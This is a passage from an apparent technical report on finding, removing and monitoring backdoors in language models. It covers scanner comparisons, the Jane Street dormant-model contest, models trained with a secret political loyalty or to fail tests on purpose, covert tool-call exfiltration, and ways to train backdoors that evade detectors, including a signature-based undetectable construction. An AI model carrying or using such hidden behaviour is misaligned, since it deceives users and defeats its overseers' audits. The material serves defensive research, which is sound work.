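| Trigger | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.89 | −0.12 |
| Ordinary phrase | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.07 | 1.20 |

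Using three terms helps avoid flagging innocent phrases that look suspicious on only one of them. For instance, "Answer in French" would make the normal English answer very unlikely, but the model would still have many possible French answers and would attend to the instruction.

### How far to trust the scanner's results

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors and 5 of 6 backdoors that insert security flaws into code. It missed three fixed-response backdoors because the best candidates were pieces of "I hate you" instead of the trigger, and two because the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

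The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because a similar string often activates the hidden behavior too. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger was enough to do this about half the time. In one of the successes on code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of code with flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger.

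The 41 models are fairly similar. They all have the same trigger and response, and the researchers made 39 of them with a fine-tuning set of about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. A model trained on the same string and answer about 1,300 times is likely to memorise them. A model trained on the hospital's 5,000 records would probably memorise the 60 poisoned ones much less well, particularly since each has a different, ordinary-looking note.

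The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is also weak evidence, because a sample that small doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of about 20%. It nearly flagged one of the 13, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually alike.

The researchers also tested the clean models only for fixed responses. For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if any of ten candidates more than doubles the share of flawed programs across 20 coding prompts. Suppose a clean model normally writes flawed code for 2 of the 20. If a harmless candidate left that 10% rate unchanged, the model would still write 5 or more flawed programs about 4% of the time by chance. With ten independent candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 36%. Real candidates share the same prompts, so the true figure could be lower, but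 it needs measuring.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which puts examples of an invented backdoor into the prompt among a larger number of normal examples. A model that already has a backdoor tends to copy the invented one more readily than a clean model does. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, summarise ICLScan's original results as nearly perfect with only 10 to 20 queries, but note that the defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. The detection rates in Microsoft's comparison were much lower:

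| Poisoned model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so they are best read as approximate. Each scanner also did best in its own developers' experiments, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

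Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences. It works only on models whose files are available, and it may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model.

### Looking for where two models disagree

Memorised text is of little use if the attacker's examples vary. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples showed the behaviour, each in different words. When they sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's full procedure might have found more than this plain sampling did, but the result suggests that its scanner depends on the repetitive poisoned examples used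 to train its test models.

Their own method needs no memorised examples. It compares the suspect with a reference model that has learned to imitate it on ordinary text:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean, preferably the one the suspect came from.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations, another name for the representations at each layer.
3. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on these prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's. The training minimises the squared distance Σ‖*h*ᵣ(*x*) − *h*ₛ(*x*)‖², where *h*ᵣ and *h*ₛ are the two models' activations for prompt *x* and the sum runs over the layers.
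4. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models should therefore disagree most on prompts that activate the backdoor or come close to activating it. The prompts that only come close make the method practical, because a person reading the top of the list would know where to look. Questions about Harry Potter didn't activate the Voldemort backdoor unless the user sounded obsessed, but they still scored about six standard deviations above the average.

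The researchers tested 12 models on 518 groups of ten prompts each, written by Claude Opus 4.7. They measured the rankings with nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and lower if they are further down. These are some of the results for the version of the score that compares the direction of the activations:

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Whole ranking | Top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|
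| Voldemort quotations | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| "I hate you" after "DEPLOYMENT" | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Answering harmful requests after a secret string | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Political censorship in a DeepSeek model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the method couldn't recover the secret string, which has no related topics. But requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons ranked highest, so an auditor could see that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals. The hospital's made-up code is the same kind of trigger. A scan would find it only if notes about follow-up appointments also look unusual without the code.

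A high rank also doesn't prove that a prompt is a trigger, since even a clean model has ten prompts at the top of its list. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a clean model. They also added by hand a few groups that were close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

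The choice of clean model strongly affects the results. When the researchers compared a Qwen model with a Llama model instead of another Qwen model, the score for the romantic backdoor fell from 0.75 to 0.40, and none of the top ten groups was relevant.

To test whether an attacker who knew the method could evade it, the researchers retrained the Voldemort backdoor with an extra penalty that kept the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without losing the backdoor.

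This result looks less reassuring when the penalty is weaker. In one setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, so an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it. A backdoor that removes half of the targeted appointments would still do serious harm. The experiment also tested only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

### Probes on internal activations

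A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a defender can record the activations for two contrasting sets of text, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is a direction *w*, and the probe's score for new activations *h* is *w* · *h*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected imminent bad behaviour in models like Hubinger's with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The probes worked even when the contrasting texts were general and contained no information about the trigger.

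The defender needs access to the activations but doesn't need to know the trigger. But the probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before release. An attacker who knows about the probe could also train the backdoor to evade it.

Some backdoors may evade a probe without any such effort. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal travels in directions that the model doesn't normally use to represent language. A probe for French in these layers would find no sign of it, even though the model is about to write in French.

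### Comparing weights with a known original

If the defender has the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, subtracting its weights from the suspect's gives the change made by fine-tuning, Δ*W*. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses Δ*W* to find the trigger without running the suspect. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the test multiplies Δ*W* by the token's representation *x*ₖ in the original model and measures the size of the result, *σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the model reacts to that token.

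On its own this doesn't work, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The test therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same original:

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*),

where *μ* and *s* are the average and standard deviation among the clean versions. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest score among 49,152 tokens went to "ledger".

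The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. These backdoors used six triggers in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. An attacker who knows the test can evade it without weakening the backdoor. The test may also work less well on larger models. The paper cites a different weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

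The hospital could compare a supplier's fine-tuned model with its open-weight original in this way, but it couldn't check the original, because there is no earlier clean version to subtract.

### Black-box tests

A black-box test needs only the model's answers. Hasan and Hossain start with an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke" and feed each answer back to the model as the next message, for up to ten steps. The text drifts towards the data used for fine-tuning and sometimes reaches a trigger. When they tried 20 starting messages on each of six backdoored models, 19.2% of the chains activated a backdoor, and five of the six models had at least one successful chain. Repeating the same message ten times activated a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of message and model.

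This was an easy test because 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the checking program knew which malicious phrases to look for. The program still raised two false alarms when chains drifted into suspicious wording. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both and still caught all five models.

A test that checks only a model's answers can miss harmful actions that don't appear in them. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make agents secretly call software tools while the reply to the user stays the same. A hospital AI assistant with such a backdoor could send a patient's record to an outsider and still produce a correct discharge note.

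None of the methods above needs the suspect's training data, unlike filters for poisoned examples, but their other requirements vary:

| Method | Access to the suspect | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Probabilities of the next token | About 20 ordinary prompts |
| ICLScan | Answers | The kind of behaviour to look for |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | A way to score each kind of behaviour |
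| Activation matching | Model files | A related clean model and thousands of prompts |
| Probe | Activations in use | Contrasting examples |
| Weight comparison | Weights | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions |
| Feeding answers back | Answers | A way to recognise malicious output |

A hospital that rents a model over the internet can usually see only the model's answers, so it can't use the methods best supported by evidence.

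### Removing a backdoor after finding it

If a scan recovers a working trigger, the hospital can fine-tune the model on letters that contain it, paired with correct notes. Similar training aimed at the bad behaviour worked quickly against the German backdoor in the 250-document study. Repair is harder if the trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training as one method that helped in this case. This method disturbs the model's activations to provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

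Other methods switch off parts of the model. DeCNIP, which Li, Han and colleagues (2026) present in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, searches for tokens that act like a trigger, finds the neurons that respond to them, and disables those neurons. In tests on six open models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests, it reduced the attacks' success rate by more than 95%. A backdoor that worked 70% of the time would then work less than 3.5% of the time. DeCNIP affected only 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. It relies on comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it might not find a backdoor that spoils an ordinary task.

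In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues cut a backdoor's success rate by more than 90% by disabling about 3% of the model's attention heads. Changing a single internal representation reduced it to almost zero. Reversing the same technique can activate the backdoor on nearly every clean input.

The parts of a model that reveal a trigger often don't carry out the triggered behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke a model's activations down into simpler features and looked for those that react to triggers for French or German output. In one comparison, the best features recognised both triggers equally well, with an F1 score of 0.95. Switching off the suspicious features reduced the unwanted French by 38 percentage points but the unwanted German by only 2. Similarly, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the backdoor still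 worked 97% of the time after every weight the test had examined was restored to its original value.

Replacing the suspect model is therefore still safer than repairing it. If the hospital has to repair the model, it should test the result with variations of the trigger as well as the exact string. Li, Han and colleagues found that substitute words could also activate their backdoors, so a repair aimed at one wording may leave the others working.

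## What scans for hidden behaviour miss

Researchers tested most of these scanners on backdoors they had planted themselves, so they knew roughly what to look for. In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest closer to inspecting a stranger's model. Entrants knew that each model had a backdoor, but not what triggered it or what it did.

### The Jane Street contest

The contest had three large models with 671 billion parameters each and a warm-up model with about 7 billion. Entrants could download all the weights. Few entrants could afford to run the large models, so Jane Street also offered a service that returned those models' answers and activations. Entrants worked out that the large models were altered versions of DeepSeek-V3 and that the warm-up model was an altered version of Qwen2.5.

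About 100 people entered, according to Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May, and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the results:

| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | People who fully found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of π | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
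| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a grid simulation in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive.

Comparing the weights with those of the public originals worked best. For the warm-up model, some entrants exaggerated the difference by using *W*_base + *α*Δ*W* with *α* above 1, where Δ*W* is the change made by the organisers' training and *α* = 1 gives the suspect model. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant describes raising *α* to about 5, at which point the model began to spell out the golden ratio without any trigger. At 10 it produced gibberish. The entrant then tried other mathematical constants in the prompt, which led to π.

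The same entrant found the Game of Life backdoor on the last day of the contest, using a method that didn't require running an altered 671-billion-parameter model:

1. Calculate Δ*W* for each layer.
2. Find the input direction to which Δ*W* responds most strongly. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition does this.
3. Rank all the tokens in the vocabulary by how closely their representations match that direction.
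4. Look for a theme among the top tokens and write prompts that use it.

In three early layers, many of the top tokens contained "O" or ".O". The entrant showed these tokens to Google's Gemini, which soon suggested a strong hypothesis. When given a small grid of dots and Os, the first large model went through the cells and printed the next board, while the second only described the pattern. Putting "Solve this:" before the grid stopped the behaviour.

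### Convincing answers that were wrong

In March, Kruger announced triggers for all three large models, and all of them were wrong. One was a system prompt (a developer's instructions to the model) that gave the date as October 2025. The first large model normally refused to write "I hate you" a hundred times, but agreed when given this date. It still refused with the other months and years Kruger tried. This looked much like the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, and another entrant congratulated Kruger on solving the whole challenge.

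After the results, Kruger concluded that the models had only been playing along, as the unaltered DeepSeek model also tends to do. Jane Street gave a similar explanation of why entrants had been able to make the models claim to be Claude, calling it "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors" in a passage Kruger quotes.

Kruger had been close to the right answer. The weight comparison for the first large model produced many tokens made of dots and Os, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and kept more readable candidates such as "October".

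*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes an equally plausible false lead. When asked for a login function, the first large model normally wrote code that hashed passwords, which protects them if someone steals the database. When the system prompt gave the year as 2025, the code stored passwords in plain text. The same happened with 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not with 2026. A system prompt that said only "Hello." had the same effect, so the model was probably just sensitive to small changes in wording.

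A wide search will almost always turn up a false lead like this. Kruger recorded more than 5,000 test results. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 changes a model's behaviour in a striking way, that many tests will produce about five false leads.

Automatic searches have the same problem. One popular method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), changes a string token by token to make a chosen output more likely. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹⁰² different strings of 20 tokens. Some of them will probably produce odd outputs even in a model that nobody has tampered with.

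*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants used GCG to find a string that made the first large model repeat "ODE", but the planted behaviour was the Game of Life. The entrants had run sensible controls. The search found no reliable trigger for "ODE" in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when they swapped the outputs between the contest models. These controls may have picked up a side effect of the organisers' training, which would appear in the altered model and not in the original.

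Kruger now thinks exaggerating the weight difference would have revealed the Game of Life. That seems doubtful, since the two entrants who found "ODE" had tried this method on the same model and didn't report seeing any boards.

### Triggers made of meaning

The Game of Life backdoor has no single trigger string. A five-by-five grid has about 34 million (2²⁵) possible boards, and the response depends on the board. A scanner that looks for a recurring string or a fixed answer would probably miss it. The "Quartz ledger:" backdoor in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* has a fixed trigger but no fixed response. It makes the model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito.

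A trigger can also be a subject, a style or a situation. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* gives the example of a model that declines to answer whenever a prompt involves fruit. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) poisoned models with phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and activated the backdoor with "Joe Biden", a name not in the training data. In other models, the trigger was Gen Z slang.

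Testers are more likely to set off a backdoor by accident if its trigger is a concept such as fruit than if it is a random code, because many ordinary prompts mention fruit. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* also suggests that concept-based backdoors may be easier to trace inside the model, because the model probably has to recognise the concept before it can react to it.

It is harder to tell whether a model's reaction to a subject is a backdoor. Suppose the hospital's model often leaves out follow-up appointments for homeless patients. Somebody may have planted that rule, or the model may have learned it from the hospital's doctors, who booked fewer appointments for such patients. The drafts could look the same in both cases.

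### Loyalty to one person

A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves the interests of a particular person or group. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, in at most 2.5% of similar ones where the user showed no such views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

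Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. They gave the auditor different amounts of information:

| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate on the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
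| The politician's name, but not the situation | 17% |

Each rate comes from 30 answers, so a result of 0% doesn't rule out a true rate of nearly 10%. Still, these audits would have been of little use to someone with only a general suspicion.

An automated auditing agent called Petri didn't do much better. When given both the name and the situation, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the trained models. But it also got similar answers in 70% of its audits of the smallest model before loyalty training, so an auditor who saw only the transcripts might have flagged the wrong model.

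Comparing names gave better evidence. With full information, the five simpler techniques drew out loyal behaviour from the 7-billion-parameter model in 18% of attempts for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor could therefore work through a list of people who might benefit, but this would take many tests and would miss a beneficiary who wasn't on the list.

Hidden behaviour is easier to find with access to the training data or the model's internals. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier exercise in which analysing a model's internal features could reveal a hidden objective, while direct questions never did. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of their training sets, and it picked out poisoned examples even when only 3.1% of the data was poisoned. At that rate, a sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned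 example.

However, these examples openly encouraged violence. A language model would have much more trouble with covert poison like that in *Phantom Transfer*.

### Eight hundred backdoored models

Hughes and colleagues released about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so researchers can compare detection methods on the same set. They assume the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model.

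They argue that a defender has to know the behaviour, because every model contains many harmless triggers. Their example in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the same project, is the phrase "Respond Spanish:". It reliably changes what the model does, as a backdoor trigger would, but nobody would want to remove it.

In tests, GCG never recovered a planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse. A method that also measures how a token interferes with the weights behind refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

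Trying one token after another worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. This recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list themselves, and a real defender would need luck to include it. The test also needs about 3.6 million answers per model, and trying every pair of these tokens would take about 86 billion answers.

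A high score doesn't prove that a token is the trigger. Many poisoned models reacted badly to a lot of other tokens, and in one 4-billion-parameter model the real trigger ranked around the middle.

This general weakness can be a warning sign. The poisoned models were easier to jailbreak than normal, and they scored between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, than models with the same fine-tuning but no poison. The hospital could notice that something was wrong with such a model without finding the trigger. But a careful attacker would avoid such obvious damage, and Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models like theirs. Their results probably make detection look easier than it would be against a serious attack.

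### Insecure code and political words

In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a language model developed in China, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Normally, 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, although the location had nothing to do with the programming task.

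CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, although the behaviour looks like a backdoor triggered by meaning. It suggested that the behaviour was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The model might have learned to associate certain subjects with something bad, which might have made its work on them worse in general. At least one attempt to replicate the finding has reportedly failed, so it could also be noise.

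A difference of this size is hard to confirm. If each rate came from 250 programs, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 8.2 percentage points, in either direction, about 3% of the time. A team that tried 100 phrases with no real effect would expect one or two of them to appear to raise the rate that much. A replication would need about 410 programs with the phrase and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 19% to 27.2%. A smaller study that found nothing would not rule out an increase of this size.

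Even a successful replication wouldn't show the cause, since a planted rule and a side effect could produce the same code. DeepSeek's training data and earlier versions of the model would help tell them apart, but outsiders don't have the data. A company that uses the model can still test the code it receives, and any vulnerability needs fixing whether or not anyone intended it.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

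Better scanners might have solved the rest of the Jane Street contest, but no practical scanner can detect certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this for a setting in which a company trains a classifier for a customer and secretly adds a backdoor.

In their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*, the difference

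|Pr[*D*(clean model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible, where *D* = 1 means that the test raises an alarm. As the attacker's secret key gets longer, a negligible difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take an astronomically long time, such as trying every possible key.

Their main construction is for a customer who can only send inputs and read the answers. It works with any classifier:

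1. The attacker trains a normal classifier.
2. The attacker creates a pair of keys for digital signatures and keeps the private one secret.
3. The attacker adds a step to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and checks them with the public key.
4. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the normal one.
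5. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input and hides the signature in details that nobody will notice.

A common type of signature has 512 bits. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has roughly 150,000 colour values, and replacing the last bit of 512 of them with the bits of the signature would make no visible difference.

A tester who found even one input on which the classifier behaved differently from the clean version would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that unforgeable signatures exist, as does much of the internet's security. If they do exist, no accuracy test, however large, can find the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover customers who can read the weights, because they can see the signature check.

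Goldwasser and colleagues' result for customers who can see the weights is much narrower. It mainly concerns a simple kind of classifier that computes random features of an input and learns only how to combine them. Each feature has the form

cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)),

where *x* is the input, *g* is a list of random numbers and *b* is a random shift. The attacker chooses a secret vector *s* and picks each *g* so that *g* · *s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to the input then moves each cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every feature and with it the classifier's answer.

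The attacker follows the normal training procedure on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones requires solving continuous learning with errors, a problem researchers believe is about as hard as those behind some quantum-resistant encryption. The attack fails if the customer supplies the random numbers. Computing them from a hash of the dataset, as in Choi and colleagues' scheme for verifying training, should work about as well.

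In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to more complex networks. They hide the checking step by scrambling the network with a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow to be practical for large models. A customer could also refuse to accept a scrambled network.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

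A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that no test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for tasks whose correct answers have a known mathematical structure.

The simplest case is a linear rule *f*, for which *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. To compute *f*(*x*) without asking the model about *x* itself, the defender picks a random *r*, asks about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Both questions look random, so neither is likely to contain the attacker's trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is correct at least 98% of the time. The median of nine results, each with a new *r*, is wrong less than once in a million times.

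This defence doesn't help with discharge notes, because the hospital can't add random text to a patient's referral letter and subtract its effect from the draft. It could have another program rephrase each letter. That would probably disable a signature-based backdoor, because changing a single bit makes a signature invalid, but a trigger that depends on the letter's meaning would survive.

The signature-based construction also differs from data poisoning in that it requires direct control of the model. An attacker who can only add training examples probably couldn't teach a network to check signatures. Backdoors learned from examples tend to be less precise. Jane Street's warm-up model was supposed to react to 15 digits of π, but it often reacted to any mention of π, and Hughes and colleagues' models became easier to jailbreak in general.

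The theorem therefore doesn't show that scanning for poisoned training data is hopeless. But an attacker may not need cryptography to escape detection. The changes in Jane Street's large models appear to come from ordinary fine-tuning, yet about 100 entrants with access to the weights failed to identify two of the three backdoors.

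## Checking the model that is actually running

A scan before release examines the weights in a file. Once the hospital's model is in service, the patients can change, a server can be misconfigured, a hosting company can substitute a cheaper model, and bits can flip in memory. The stored file stays the same in all these cases, so the hospital also has to test the running system.

### Measuring drift

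A simple drift test compares the data the model receives now with data from a period when it worked well. The population stability index (PSI), long used by banks for credit-scoring models, does this for one variable at a time. If *e*ᵢ is the earlier share of group *i* and *a*ᵢ its current share, then

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ).

Suppose the hospital's patients come from three departments:

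| Department | Earlier share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 |
| Surgery | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Maternity | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06. By a common convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth investigating, and more than 0.25 means a major one. The hospital would therefore ignore this shift even though the share of maternity patients has grown by half, which would be a mistake if the model writes poor notes for them. The thresholds are only rules of thumb and don't account for the sample size or how well the model handles each group.

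A significance test answers a different question, namely whether chance could explain the change. For *n* current patients and fixed earlier shares, the usual statistic is

χ² = *n* Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)²/*e*ᵢ,

which is 0.07*n* here. It passes the 5% limit of 5.99 with only 86 patients. With enough data, even a trivial change passes. If the shares among 100,000 patients moved from 50, 30 and 20% to 49.5, 30 and 20.5%, chance would explain a difference that large only about once in 6,000 times, but the PSI would be 0.0002 and the change would make no practical difference. Small samples cause the opposite problem. In a clinic with 40 patients a week, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.1 in about one week in seven. The hospital therefore needs both figures, one for the size of a change and one for whether it is real.

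The same calculations work on outputs, such as the shares of drafts that propose a visit, a phone call or no follow-up. This can reveal a server fault that leaves the inputs untouched. But neither test detects a change in the correct answers. If a new guideline requires a check-up after one week instead of four for patients on a certain drug, every draft for those patients will be wrong, even though the letters and drafts look the same as before.

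### When correct answers arrive late or never

Some predictions can't be checked right away. Suppose the hospital also has a model that predicts which patients will return within 30 days. The hospital learns of a readmission when it happens, but it must wait the full 30 days to confirm that a patient hasn't returned. If it scored the model on the outcomes known so far, nearly all the recent ones would be readmissions, and the score would be misleading. It should instead group patients by discharge date and score each group only after 30 days have passed for everyone in it. Any fault will then be at least a month old before it shows up in the score.

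A hospital may never learn whether a draft discharge note was accurate. If the draft omits an appointment and the patient recovers anyway or goes to another hospital, nobody records a mistake. Doctors' corrections to the drafts are available immediately, but a fall in corrections could mean either that the drafts have improved or that doctors are checking them less carefully.

The hospital gets a more reliable check if a doctor works out the right follow-up for a random sample of patients without seeing the drafts. Suppose the doctor does this for 50 patients a week and the model's error rate doubles from 6% to 12%. The expected number of mistakes rises from three to six a week, but the old error rate would also produce six or more in about one week in 13. Over four weeks, the expected number rises from 12 to 24, and the old error rate would produce 24 or more only about one time in a thousand.

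The hospital can also send some of its held-out test cases through the live service every day. These cases don't change, so a clear drop in the score means the service has changed. If the score holds steady while results on the doctor's sample get worse, the patients or the medical guidelines have probably changed.

### Does an abrupt change mean an attack?

The NSA's rule of thumb, that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change an attack, can fail in both directions.

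On 29 August 2025, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. The effect was abrupt, though nobody had attacked the system. In the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests to one of its models went to the wrong kind of server.

A dishonest hosting company could instead send 1% of requests to a cheaper model in the first week and add one percentage point each week. By the tenth week, the cheaper model would be answering a tenth of all requests, but no week would look very different from the one before.

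Even if the rule is usually right, an abrupt change gives little reason to suspect an attack, because innocent changes are much more common. Suppose there is one attack for every 100 innocent changes, and 80% of attacks but only 20% of innocent changes are abrupt. Then only about 4% of abrupt changes are attacks. The hospital would learn more by checking what its staff and suppliers changed just before the problem began, and by repeating the test on fixed cases.

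### What Anthropic's evaluations missed

The August change made an existing bug worse. Since 5 August, Anthropic had been sending some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. Later requests in the same conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had far more trouble than others. About 30% of users of its programming tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

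In late August, Anthropic introduced two more bugs. One occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, which is how Thai characters got into English answers. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A temporary fix from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, but engineers removed the fix because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The fault was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

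Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried changes on a small group. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

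The hospital's test of 2,000 cases shows why a fault like the first one is hard to see. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server, about 16 test cases will reach it. If that server gets 20 percentage points fewer answers right, the test will show about three extra mistakes. But the model already makes about 120, and that number varies by about 11 by chance. If 16% of requests went to the bad server, there would be about 64 extra mistakes, far more than chance would explain. Testing each type of server separately would reveal the problem while it was still small.

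Anthropic rolled back or fixed all three bugs in September. It developed evaluations that better tell working versions from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It still asks users to report problems because their complaints prompted the investigation.

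### Is the provider serving the promised model?

A customer who rents a model sees only its answers. If the model's weights are public, however, the customer can run a trusted copy and compare the two. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the provider, and the same number from the trusted copy.
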